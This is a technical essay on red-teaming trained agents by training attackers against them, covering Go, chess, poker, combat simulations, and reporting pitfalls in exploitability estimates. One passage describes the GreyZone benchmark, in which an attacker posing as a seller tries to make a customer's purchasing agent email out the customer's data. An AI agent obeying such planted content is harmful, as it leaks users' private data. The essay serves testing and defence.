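| Always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
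| Random action | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response did very well against the player that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is correct for that player. It missed about a third of the value against the random player, since winning the most from that player requires planning several actions ahead. Learned search could plan that far ahead, but it missed almost a third of the value against the player that always calls. A tester who ran both attackers and kept the better result for each policy would have found at least 98.9% of the value every time.

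The paper describes the game as no-limit hold'em in its text but as limit hold'em in the table's caption. The caption is probably right, because Lisý and Bowling calculate that a player who always calls can lose about 50 big blinds per hand in their no-limit game, far more than the 2.33 this paper reports.

### An exploit in Go and a failure in chess

The larger tests used Timbers and colleagues' own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing itself. In Go, its neural network won every game against two established programs even without search. The attacker still learned to beat the AlphaZero version at every search setting, though it took longer to find the exploit when the program searched more. Wang and colleagues cite a later version of the study in which the attacker won 90% of games against the program without search and 65% when the program searched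 800 positions per move.

The exploit depended on how computers score Go. At the end of a game, human players remove stones that could not have escaped capture, but most computer versions count every stone left on the board. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero predicted with high confidence that it would win, both players passed, and the attacker won under the computer's rules. Human players would have scored the same board as a win for AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero had encountered such boards only at the beginning of its training and had forgotten how to evaluate them.

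This is a real weakness under the rules the program played by, but it would not matter in a game between people. An attacker in a combat simulation can similarly learn to exploit an error in the physics or the scoring. The tester should watch recordings of successful attacks and ask whether they would work outside the simulation. If not, the tester can fix the simulation or patch blue and train again. Wang and colleagues did this after their first attacker used the passing trick, which also depended on computer scoring, and their next attacker won by capturing stones.

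Timbers and colleagues attribute their attacker's failure against later copies of the chess program to a lack of early wins to learn from. They suggest first training the attacker's network to predict the results of games between existing agents, so that it has learned something about the game before it plays the program.

Their other results support this explanation. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the attacker drew about 10% of its chess games, so it had trouble turning an advantage into a win. The full program was also limited, beating level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish but no stronger version. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that the later copies were robust. Wang and colleagues' attacker also started with a randomly initialized network, but it trained against a curriculum of weaker opponents. It could learn even from lost games, because its network was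 trained to predict details such as who would own each point on the board.

### KataGo's rating and its exploitability

KataGo shows that a system can play at a superhuman level and still be highly exploitable. When searching 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to Wang and colleagues' main attacker. Allowing for sampling error, the attacker scored at least 46 percentage points above even, out of a possible 50. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Many Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody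 had exploited the weakness before.

### Comparing systems by their attackers' gains

Later studies often train attackers against several systems and treat the one that loses least as the most robust, but lower bounds alone can't justify that conclusion. If attackers gain at least 0.1 from one system and at least 0.3 from another, the first may still be more exploitable. The comparison is valid only if the attackers came about equally close to a best response against both systems.

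In "JiangJun", Li and colleagues compare their xiangqi program with a standard program in the style of AlphaZero by training an attacker against each. The attackers won 8.41% of games against JiangJun and 25.53% against the standard program, and the researchers conclude that JiangJun is appreciably closer to optimal play. But a copy of either program would score half against the original, counting a draw as half a win. To match that, the attackers needed draws in at least 83% of games against JiangJun and 49% of games against the standard program. With fewer draws, neither result would prove that the program was exploitable. JiangJun also beat the standard program in more than 85% of their games, so the attacker trained against JiangJun may have had fewer early wins to learn from.

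An attacker's gain can also track a system's progress during training. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) measured this gain for Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands. In the three-player version, they trained a fresh attacker for each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. Attackers won about 1.0 unit per round against a version with only 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. The most a player can win per round from successful bids is 2 units. Three copies of Solly would average zero across the seats, so even the later versions had a clear weakness.

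Dewey and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds. An attacker with a network four times as wide won no more. Limited network capacity therefore probably doesn't explain the falling gains, but the larger attacker used the same learning method and could have missed the same opportunities. In the two-player game, the attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly, and elite human players won 52% of 100. The human result has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to reveal the weakness that the attacker found.

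Ding's *Street Fighter* experiments have the opposite problem, because the attackers beat every agent. He compared agents from five methods of training two sides against each other. In independent learning, both sides use standard reinforcement learning at the same time. Two-timescale learning does the same, but one side learns more slowly. Fictitious self-play trains against randomly chosen past opponents. The other two methods are PSRO, which Rudolph and colleagues also tested, and league training with specialists, as in AlphaStar. Ding took the agents with the highest Elo ratings from each method and trained new attackers against them until the attackers stopped improving. He also attacked an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

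| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Built-in opponent only | – | 0.99 / 0.99 |

The frozen agents played on either the left or the right side of the screen. On the left, the league agent was rated 600 points above the independent learner, a gap that corresponds to a 97% win rate. Attackers still beat the two agents 94% and 96% of the time. Results varied by up to about five percentage points across three training runs, so this two-point difference could easily be chance. On the right, the lowest-rated agent lost slightly less often to its attackers than the league agent did.

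Ding concludes that training two sides together makes agents somewhat more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The attackers' average win rates mostly support this, but they are so close to 1 that they barely distinguish the methods. A tester could learn more from how much training each attack took. Ding also calls the attacker's win rate the exploitability. Subtracting the 0.5 that an evenly matched opponent would score gives lower bounds on exploitability of 0.38 to 0.50.

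Human testers also found weaknesses without any training runs. A defensive posture with well-timed low kicks beat the agents rather consistently. Simple attacks like this take little effort to try, and any that succeeds gives a valid lower bound.

The choice of attacker can also change which system looks most robust. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) used two kinds of attacker in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. One kind planned its moves from only a few samples of its opponents' policies, and the other was the best attacker the researchers found for each system. Two systems trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable by the first kind than a system that imitated human games, but the order was less clear against the best attackers.

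The Diplomacy study also warns that in a game with many players, an attacker's small gain doesn't prove that the agents it faces are skilled. Even agents that play badly can limit a lone attacker's gain if they all follow a fixed plan and unite against anyone who departs from it.

A tester can rely less on any one attacker by training several and reporting the highest gain. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, do this for policies that control up to 10,000 agents at once. They train two attackers with different reinforcement-learning methods, add a third that picks the best immediate action, and report the maximum. The highest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, although the tester should measure the winning attacker again on fresh episodes. The researchers call their result a tight lower bound, but all three attackers could miss the same weakness, so taking the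 maximum doesn't by itself make the bound tight.

An exploitability score can also be low because of how it is scaled. The paper reports an exploitability below 0.05 in a simulated battle, after dividing the attacker's gain by R × H/(1 − γ). Here R is the largest reward in one step, H is the planning horizon of 100 steps, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. As the paper defines it, total reward must lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so no attacker can gain more than 2R/(1 − γ). Dividing this maximum by the paper's scale gives 2/H, or 0.02. If the calculation followed these definitions, every policy would have scored below 0.05, however exploitable it was.

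## Testing against a population of attackers

Training several attackers and keeping the highest gain helps only if the attackers find different weaknesses. Reinforcement learning builds on whatever works first, so runs that start alike may all learn the same attack.

Even an attacker that finds the worst weakness gives no information about the others. In the three-route game, blue's coverage is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a best response attacks only route 3. Suppose blue's developers react by moving 0.2 of the coverage from route 2 to route 3. The old attacker's success rate falls from 0.74 to 0.62, but attacks on route 2 now succeed at a rate of 0.74, so blue is exactly as exploitable as before. A tester with one attacker per route would have found this without training a new one.

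Researchers have mostly built populations of agents to train strong players in games where strategies beat each other in cycles. A tester can reuse these agents as opponents.

### How populations grow

*Fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, starts with one policy for each side. In every round, each side trains a best response to the average of everything the other side has played. The output is each side's average over all rounds. In the cycle described earlier, blue covered route 1, then 2, then 3, and red had to beat only the latest version. A red that trains against all three versions equally can't gain more than 0.60, so training doesn't push it to specialize against any one of them. Balduzzi and colleagues note in their 2019 paper on open-ended learning that the method has guarantees in games small enough to write out as a table. In larger games, the average becomes a pool of saved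 neural networks from which the training program draws opponents at random. If the pool contains ten saved versions of nearly the same blue, they can make up most of what red trains against.

*Double oracle* (2003) replaces the plain average with an equilibrium. Each side starts with a few policies and an *oracle*, a procedure that finds a best response to any mixture of opponents. The method fills in the cross-play table for the current pools and computes its equilibrium. Each side's oracle then finds a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, and the method adds any new policies to the pools. This repeats until neither oracle finds an improvement, and the method returns the two pools with their equilibrium.

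Suppose that both sides in the three-route game know only routes 1 and 2. The table shows what happens.

| Red's pool | Blue's pool | Success rate at the pools' equilibrium | Red's best response gains | Blue's best response concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At first, both sides split evenly between the two routes they know, and half of the attacks succeed. Blue can't do better against that red, but red can do better by attacking route 3, which nobody covers and where attacks succeed at a rate of 0.80. Once red has route 3, it attacks nothing else, so blue's oracle adds a defender for that route. With all three routes in both pools, the success rate settles at the game value of 0.60.

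The game value always lies between the figures in the last two columns, because a best response never does worse than an equilibrium policy. After the first round, a tester knows the value is between 0.50 and 0.80.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Balduzzi and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Marc Lanctot and others, extends double oracle to games that are too large for exact best responses. It replaces the oracle with reinforcement learning, so each member of a pool is a trained network. The program estimates the table's entries by playing games. The user also chooses which mixture of opponents the next agent trains against. If the mixture is uniform, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play. Filling in the table takes more computation as the pools grow, because each new agent has to play every existing opponent.

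*League training* gives agents different roles, such as main agent and exploiter in AlphaStar's league. Czarnecki and colleagues describe the exploiters as an attempt to cover the cycles among strategies at the main agents' level of strength. DeepMind's aim was to produce the main agents, but a tester may find the exploiters more useful.

None of these methods adds much if the frozen system is the only defender. Blue's equilibrium mixture is then always the frozen policy, so double oracle trains against the same target in every round, which just repeats the single-attacker training of the previous section. To get a varied red pool, the tester needs other defenders, such as older versions of blue or scripted ones. The resulting attackers have trained against those stand-ins, so each promising one still needs training against blue itself.

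### Unexploitable by the pool

After the first round of the example, no attacker in the pool gains more than 0.50 against blue's even split between routes 1 and 2, so that defender is unexploitable within the pool. But an attack on route 3 gains 0.80, so the defender's exploitability in the full game is 0.20.

An exact oracle finds route 3 immediately, but a learned oracle may miss it. If it does, the loop stops with the two pools in equilibrium and a success rate of 0.50, the same output it would give if routes 1 and 2 were the only ones. The bracket also fails, because a learned attacker may gain less than a best response would, so its gain is no longer an upper limit on the value.

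A report that blue is "at equilibrium" or "robust to the population" is therefore a statement about the pool. The strength of that statement depends on how good the search was in the last round, when it found nothing.

### Comparing two pools

Averaging over members doesn't help a tester much in comparing two red pools. In the three-route game, every fixed attack has the same average against the three fixed defenders, so a pool that lacks route 3 looks as good as a complete one.

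Balduzzi and colleagues propose *relative population performance* instead. One player picks an agent from the first pool, the other picks one from the second, and both pick with the best possible probabilities. In symbols,

v(P, Q) = Σ Aᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the payoff of agent i in pool P against agent j in pool Q, and the probabilities p and q form an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, they all give the same result. Balduzzi and colleagues define the measure for symmetric games, where zero means that the pools are even, but the calculation also works for a red pool against a blue one. Against the three fixed defenders, the pool with routes 1 and 2 scores 0.50, because blue can leave route 3 uncovered. The complete pool scores 0.60.

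Adding copies of an attacker doesn't change the pool's score. With nine extra attackers on route 1, the equilibrium spreads the same total probability over ten agents instead of one, and the score is still 0.50. An attacker that splits evenly between routes 1 and 2 doesn't change the score either, even though it isn't a copy of any one member, because the player could already mix the two. Adding an agent never lowers a pool's score, so a tester can safely include one that may not help.

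Relative population performance has a serious limit for testing because it measures only how hard a pool is to beat. A pool that contains only the attacker who picks each of the three routes equally often scores the same as the complete pool of specialists, although it can't expose blue's weakness on route 3. Similarly, Balduzzi and colleagues describe two sets of rock, paper and scissors agents that tie even though one wins its good matchups more reliably and would gain more against an opponent who only plays rock. A tester therefore also needs to know the highest gain that any member of the pool achieves against blue.

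### When training against a pool guarantees progress

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training against a pool can't cycle if the pool contains a whole Nash cluster. Any new policy that beats every agent in such a pool belongs to a stronger cluster.

A policy that beats every member of a cluster must come from a stronger cluster. Such a policy also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture on average, which no strategy left after removing all stronger clusters can do.

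Nobody can check the condition in a large game, because the theorem refers to clusters of all possible strategies, and a tester sees only those in the table. Among the earlier entrants, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three belong to the same cluster. But if the table contains only A and B, A forms a complete cluster by itself. When training then produces C, which beats A, the tester will seem to have reached a stronger cluster, although training has only moved around the cycle. To rule this out, the tester would have to cluster every strategy in the game, which is infeasible even for tic-tac-toe. Czarnecki and colleagues note, for a simplified version of their theory, that finding out how large the pool must be would mean searching the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly.

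The theorem also requires a policy that beats every member of the pool, not just one that beats them on average or beats their equilibrium mixture. No policy can beat every member if the pool contains the strongest cluster, so a failed search could mean either that the pool already contains that cluster or that the search was poor.

A simulation in the same paper gives some idea of how pool size affects training. It used the tables of ready-made agents for the games described earlier. Each run began with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. With small pools, training cycled. Above a critical pool size, it reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment on games that people play. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no pool size was large enough. The simulation makes training look easier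 than it is, because it chose from a finished list and so never missed a suitable agent.

### Evidence on whether populations help

Most of the evidence concerns using populations to train a defender, and it is less informative about how well they test one. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) studied six agents that share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, an agent can claim a unit or yield. If one agent claims the unit, it gets all of it. If several do, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest. If none do, the unit goes to whichever agent has the least. Savcı trained agents to share fairly even when some of the six were selfish, then froze them and trained a new selfish agent against them. The score is the selfish agent's share of everything received, divided by a fair share. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means the selfish agent got everything.

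Policies trained against a league of past attackers kept this ratio between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on c. Policies trained against a fixed script that always claims had ratios of 1.90 to 2.24. The improvement probably came from facing an opponent that learns, rather than from the league itself. At the two lowest values of c, Savcı also trained policies against a single learning attacker and against four of them. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the league's, but five runs per method could have been too few to detect a modest difference.

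Savcı then ran the always-claim script against the league-trained policies. The script's ratio was 1.28 at the lowest waste, c = 0.3, and 3.93 at the highest, c = 0.9, more than three times the 1.20 that the freshly trained attacker had reached. Savcı's explanation is that the policies punish claiming, so a learning attacker holds back until the last quarter of the episode, while the script claims regardless of punishment.

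The trained attacker may still have done better at its own task. It maximized the amount it collected, but the ratio measures its share. At c = 0.9, it got about a fifth of roughly 96 units, or 19 units. The script got about two thirds of a much smaller total, because contested claims wasted most of the resource. Under the game's rules, a script with that share could collect at most about 16 units in a run. A tester should train attackers on the number the test reports and include simple scripts in the pool, because they take almost no compute to run.

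In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared self-play, fictitious play and double oracle in competitive Pokémon. Two players each command a team of creatures and choose their moves simultaneously. There are about 10¹³⁹ possible teams. The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams, using the same number of training steps for every method. Some agents started from random networks and others from a network that imitated human players.

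Starting from human play helped more than any choice of opponents. Among agents that started from human play, self-play ranked first under α-Rank for 1, 4 and 64 teams, and double oracle ranked first for 16. Angliss and colleagues call the differences negligible for every set larger than one team. An earlier version of the study (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found fictitious play the most reliable. Neither version shows a clear advantage for training against a population.

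The 2025 version also found a cycle. With one team, the agent trained by fictitious play from a random start beat the one trained by fictitious play from human play in 83 of 100 games. The second agent beat the double oracle agent in 83 of 100, and the double oracle agent beat the first in 62 of 100. The last result is the least certain, at 2.4 standard errors from even. Training against a population evidently did not prevent cycles among the resulting agents. The results looked more transitive with larger sets of teams, though averaging over many matchups can also hide cycles within them.

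For each set of teams, the researchers trained attackers against the top-ranked agent. The abstract of the 2026 version says that agents become more exploitable as the number of teams grows. The results support this only weakly, because the attackers won nearly 100% of games against almost every agent, which hides any differences between those agents. The exception was the agent trained on a single team, which lost notably less often when the attacker started from a random network. However, all the attackers were trained on that same team. The single-team agent had used it in every training game and the 64-team agent in only about one in 64, so the difference may reflect practice with that team.

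The single-team agent's resistance disappeared when the attacker started from the network that imitated human players. A tester who had trained ten attackers from random networks might have called the agent fairly robust, but one attacker with a better starting network would have shown otherwise. Varying the attackers' starting networks may therefore matter more than adding attackers.

PSRO did badly in most of the exact tests by Rudolph and colleagues, but ten million steps may have been too few for a method that has to divide its training among a series of best responses. The tests measured how exploitable PSRO's own players were. They didn't measure how well those players find flaws in a frozen system, and a pool of exploitable attackers could still be good at that.

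### Does variety mean coverage?

If attackers are useful because they differ, a tester needs a way to measure the differences. One option is to compare behaviour, such as flight paths or how often each attacker uses each action, but this can overstate or understate the differences that matter. Two drones may reach route 1 along very different paths and have the same chance of success. Two others may fly together until the last turn, where one takes route 2 and the other route 3, and a measure that averages over the whole flight would show almost no difference between them.

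Balduzzi and colleagues therefore measure variety by results. Their *effective diversity* takes a pool's equilibrium and adds up the winning margins between its members, each weighted by the probability of that pairing:

d(P) = Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0) pᵢ pⱼ

For the entrants in the earlier table, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. There are three winning margins of 0.6 among them, so the effective diversity is 3 × 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.2. Entrant D picks its routes at random and behaves unlike the other three, but it loses to all of them, so it adds nothing. A copy of A would add nothing either. If one agent beats all the others, the effective diversity is zero.

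They also built a version of PSRO that increases this number. It trains each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents that the agent already beats or ties with, to develop its strengths. Training agents on their weaknesses has the opposite effect in rock-paper-scissors, because a rock that learns to beat paper becomes more like scissors, and the three styles grow more alike. In Blotto and a related game, the new method's pools beat those of self-play, fictitious play and ordinary PSRO over a wide range of training budgets. But when the researchers pooled every version that self-play had produced, that pool slightly outperformed those of fictitious play and ordinary PSRO in Blotto. The comparison used relative population performance, so it doesn't show which pool would find the most weaknesses in a given system.

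Balduzzi and colleagues warn that their method can produce many narrow specialists, each with an exploit that works on only one opponent. This is a failure if the goal is to train a good player, but a tester may want such specialists, provided that one of them has an exploit that works on blue.

Results-based measures have a different weakness because they depend on which defenders are in the pool. Suppose every stand-in defender always covers route 3. Attacks on that route succeed only 20% of the time, so the equilibrium drops them, and the tester loses the attack that gains the most against blue. If the defenders all cover route 1 instead, attacks on routes 2 and 3 both gain 0.80 and look identical, although they gain 0.62 and 0.74 against blue. Balduzzi and colleagues note more generally that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that the pool only partly shows.

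A tester should therefore be cautious about discarding attackers based on a diversity score. Running an existing attacker against blue for 385 games takes little compute compared with training a new one, and it directly measures how well the attacker does against blue, which the score can only indicate indirectly.

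## Checking whether the attacker was strong enough

A large and varied pool of attackers can still produce a low measured gain because every attacker in it is weak. Testers can't directly measure how much gain the attackers missed, but they can test the red team on a case where the achievable gain is known before relying on it elsewhere.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this for automated tools that attack AI agents. It has 46 attack scenarios in 10 existing applications. In one, the attacker plays a seller on a shopping site and tries to make a customer's purchasing agent email it the customer's data. A separate program checks the outgoing email, so a success counts only if real data left the system. If one tool succeeds in a scenario and another fails, the second tool has missed a real weakness. The benchmark also separates attacks that the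 agent resisted from attacks that never reached it. A combat simulation needs the same distinction, because the tester learns nothing about blue from an attacker that crashes on take-off. So far, Zhou and colleagues have published only two preliminary case studies of one tool, so the results don't yet show which tools miss the most weaknesses.

### Planted and known weaknesses

The most direct check is to run the red team on a system whose weakness the tester already knows. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers. The attacks it studies look for a tiny change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers often present a failed attack as evidence that a defence works, but stronger attacks later break most of those defences.

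For each image, Zimmermann and colleagues build a modified classifier that is certain to have a weakness. They generate random variations of the image, some well inside the range of changes the attack may make and some at the edge of that range. They replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to put the inner variations in one class and the edge variations in another. If the new layer separates the two sets perfectly, every edge variation is a permitted change that flips the classifier's answer. If it doesn't, they skip the image. An attack that finds nothing in the modified classifier is too weak to support any claim about the original one.

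Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attack failed it in 11 cases. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11, and the researchers show that stronger attacks break the other two. The stronger attacks passed the test.

A planted weakness can be too easy to find. To measure this, Zimmermann and colleagues try about as many random changes as the real attack tries. If random guessing finds the weakness too, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong. Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack might pass the test without having to deal with the detector. For these defences, they add a second test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. An adequate attack has to pass both tests, but passing both doesn't prove that it is strong.

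A tester can plant weaknesses in a combat simulation in much the same way. Suppose the tester alters blue so that its interceptors hold fire for ten seconds whenever two drones approach from the north together. A script that uses this flaw succeeds 90% of the time, and the best attacker that ignores it succeeds 30% of the time. The tester trains the red team against the altered system without revealing the flaw, and the red team succeeds 75% of the time. It has recovered (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 75% of the gain available from the flaw.

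One planted flaw is not enough, because red teams may find some kinds of flaw and miss others. If red finds nine out of ten flaws that take a single manoeuvre to exploit, but only two out of ten that take four manoeuvres in a row, its failure to beat the real blue is weak evidence that blue has no flaws of the harder kind. Small sets of flaws also leave red's miss rate uncertain. A red team that misses 26% of flaws would still find ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on ten flaws rules out only miss rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate of 10%, red has to find 29 out of 29.

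Systems with known weaknesses can also show whether an attacker is strong enough. Anyone with a new method for attacking Go programs can first try it on the undefended KataGo, which has already lost to a trained attacker. Small games with exact solutions also work, though a good result in them may not carry over to larger games, as Timbers and colleagues found in poker.

The main limitation of planted flaws is that testers can plant only those they can imagine. Nobody would have thought to plant the weakness that attackers later found in KataGo. The red team may also find a flaw that the tester didn't plant, and its gain can then exceed the script's. In that case, the tester should run the same attack on the unaltered system, which may have the flaw too.

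### Gain against training effort

The next check is to plot the attacker's gain against the amount of training. If the gain is still rising when training stops, the final value understates what the attacker could have achieved.

Plotting training effort on a linear axis can hide that an attacker is still improving. Suppose an attacker gains 0.40 after one million episodes, 0.46 after two million, 0.52 after four million and 0.58 after eight million. Every doubling has added 0.06, and there is no sign that the next one would add less. But on a linear axis the curve seems to level off, because the second million episodes add 0.06 and the last four million add only 0.015 per million. Testers should therefore plot training effort on a logarithmic axis and report how much the last doubling added.

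An attacker's progress can also speed up late in training. Tseng and colleagues planned to train one of their Go attackers for 200 million steps. At 190 million steps, after the equivalent of 272 days on one GPU, its win rate began to rise noticeably faster, so they extended the run. They would have missed this change if they had planned to stop at 180 million steps.

The curve should use the same conditions as the final test. Another of their attackers kept winning more of its training games without getting any stronger in evaluation, where KataGo used different settings. They noticed the gap and changed the training settings to match. The curve should also show the attacker's results against blue specifically. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of simulated robots that compete in sports-like games, shows training curves for the median opponent in each game and puts the full set in a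 supplement. A median curve can show steady progress even if the attacker is making none against one of the opponents.

A flat curve is most misleading when the attacker has never won. Suppose a successful attack requires the right choice among four options at ten points in a row. An attacker that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes (4¹⁰). If only complete success is rewarded, it has about a 9% chance of getting any reward in 100,000 episodes. In the other 91% of runs, the curve stays at zero, just as it would if no successful attack existed. Timbers and colleagues blame this kind of problem for their failed chess attacks.

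A tester should therefore report how often the attacker succeeded during training. If it never succeeded, the flat curve is not evidence that blue is robust. The usual remedies are to reward partial progress or, as Wang and colleagues did in Go, to train the attacker against weaker versions of the target first.

An attacker that sometimes wins may still settle on a mediocre attack, such as always taking route 2 in the three-route game. Its curve then levels off even though a better attack exists, and it can pass the game-value check.

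### Repeats with different seeds, methods and access

Training is partly random, so one run may miss what another would find. If runs are independent and each has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, three runs find it at least once with probability 66% and ten runs with probability 97%. More runs won't help if the training method can't find the weakness at all.

Timbers and colleagues repeated their attack on the chess program in three separate runs and got similar results. They did not tune the attack's settings in chess or Go because the experiments were too expensive. Apart from bug fixes, they report the first run in each case. The repeats suggest that the chess result doesn't depend much on the random seed, but they don't show whether different settings would have worked better.

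Changing the attacker's algorithm or starting network is a stronger test than changing its seed, because it can remove whatever caused the attack to fail. In the Pokémon experiments, for example, one agent seemed fairly resistant until the attackers started from a network that imitated human players.

A tester can also give the attacker more access than a real enemy would have, such as the positions of units that blue normally hides. Any gain from this attacker overstates blue's weakness, but the test helps explain why the original attacker failed. If the new attacker still finds nothing, a lack of information probably wasn't the reason. If its gain is much larger, the tester can study how it wins and try to train an attacker with realistic access to do the same, perhaps by starting from recordings of the successful attacks.

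### Attackers trained against other systems

If an attacker built for another system gains more against blue than the attacker trained on blue, the training missed a stronger attack. For example, Savcı's fixed script took a larger share of the resource than the trained attacker, although the two had different objectives.

The opposite result proves little, because an attack can be useless against a system it wasn't built for. But *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) proves that an attacker can't do much worse than intended if the opponent it trained against is close enough to the real one. If ε is the distance between the two opponents' policies, the loss is at most proportional to √ε. This guarantee is weak because halving the maximum loss requires a training opponent four times as close to the real one. Borrowed attackers are therefore most informative when they come from earlier versions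 of blue or from very similar systems.

### A test with 2,328 attackers per agent

Testers may also train a new attacker using settings, such as the learning rate, that produced a strong attacker against another system. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that reusing settings this way can badly understate the danger.

The researchers trained agents to control three simulated walking or running robots, called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The attackers change the agent's sensor readings at each step, by no more than a fixed amount, to make its total reward as low as possible; they are not opposing players. The researchers compared six ways of training agents to withstand this, including their own method, Advis. Advis estimates an agent's worst-case reward by reweighting data from ordinary training, which avoids the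 computation needed to train an attacker alongside the agent.

They used three types of learned attack. Robust SARSA learns to estimate how good each of the agent's actions is and uses the estimates to steer the agent towards bad ones. SA-RL learns directly how to change the readings. PA-AD learns which action to push the agent towards, then calculates a change in the readings to do so.

Each agent faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, or 2,328 in total. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. The paper's lists of settings contain 432, 200 and 144 combinations for the three attacks, so the 2,328 attackers correspond to 776 combinations with three random seeds each.

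Andam and colleagues ran all 432 PA-AD combinations against agents from the six training methods to find out whether the best settings carry over. For each method they listed the strongest 5%, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists. They measured similarity by dividing the number of combinations on both lists by the number on either, so two lists that share half their entries score one third. The similarities were low. Settings that produced strong attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another, so a tester who tuned the attack on one system and reused the settings could easily conclude, wrongly, that the next system was robust.

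Some of the difference between the lists may be chance. Training is random, so repeating the experiment with the same agent would also change which combinations ranked highest. Comparing two repeats would show how much overlap to expect when the target stays the same. Low overlap also doesn't show how much weaker the reused settings are, because a combination just outside the top 5% may be almost as good.

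The type of attack also mattered a great deal. For each type, the table gives the lowest reward to which any attacker reduced the agent in Walker2d.

| Training method | Reward without attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 | 543 |
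| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 | 222 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 | 185 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would have reported a worst case of 4,701 for the PA-ATLA agent, almost three times its true lowest score of 1,624. With SA-RL or PA-AD alone, the tester would have ranked that agent above the Advis agent. Only Robust SARSA, which had the fewest attackers, exposed its weakness. The agent with the highest reward without an attack had the lowest reward under attack.

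Advis had the highest worst-case score on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, however, it beat the runner-up by only 4,111 to 4,028, with standard deviations of several hundred. The researchers also used the same attackers to choose which version of each agent to report and to produce the reported scores, which tends to inflate the scores. In a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they ran the same test on other methods. Several did much better than Advis on Walker2d, and the best of them had a worst-case score of 4,644.

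Averages across attackers gave the wrong ranking. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under the 432 PA-AD attacks. The agent ranked first by both the mean and the median suffered catastrophic drops in reward under a few attacks, while another agent never collapsed. Neither measure gives much weight to a few disastrous results among hundreds of good ones.

Their scores for individual attackers can similarly hide rare bad episodes. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes, and its score is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of results. If an agent earned 4,000 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the other 20%, its mean would be 3,200 but its interquartile mean would still be 4,000. A tester worried about rare disasters should therefore look at the worst episodes as well as the worst attackers.

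### Cost and what carries over

Testing the six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or 1,382 per method. According to the companion paper, PA-AD took 935 of those 1,382 hours, SA-RL took 275 and Robust SARSA took 172. Each method was tested with 2,328 attackers, which averages about 36 minutes per attacker. If each had taken as much compute as Wang and colleagues' main Go attacker, the 2,328 attackers would have taken about five million days on one graphics processor.

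Random search may reduce the computation needed to find a strong attacker. Andam and colleagues tried 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen settings for Robust SARSA against the PA-ATLA agent. None of the resulting attackers was stronger than the best from the full search, but they came closer as the number of settings grew. This is because the chance that at least one of n random settings falls in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 30% for 7 settings, 76% for 28 and 94% for 56. The calculation does not cover settings outside the search range or other types of attack.

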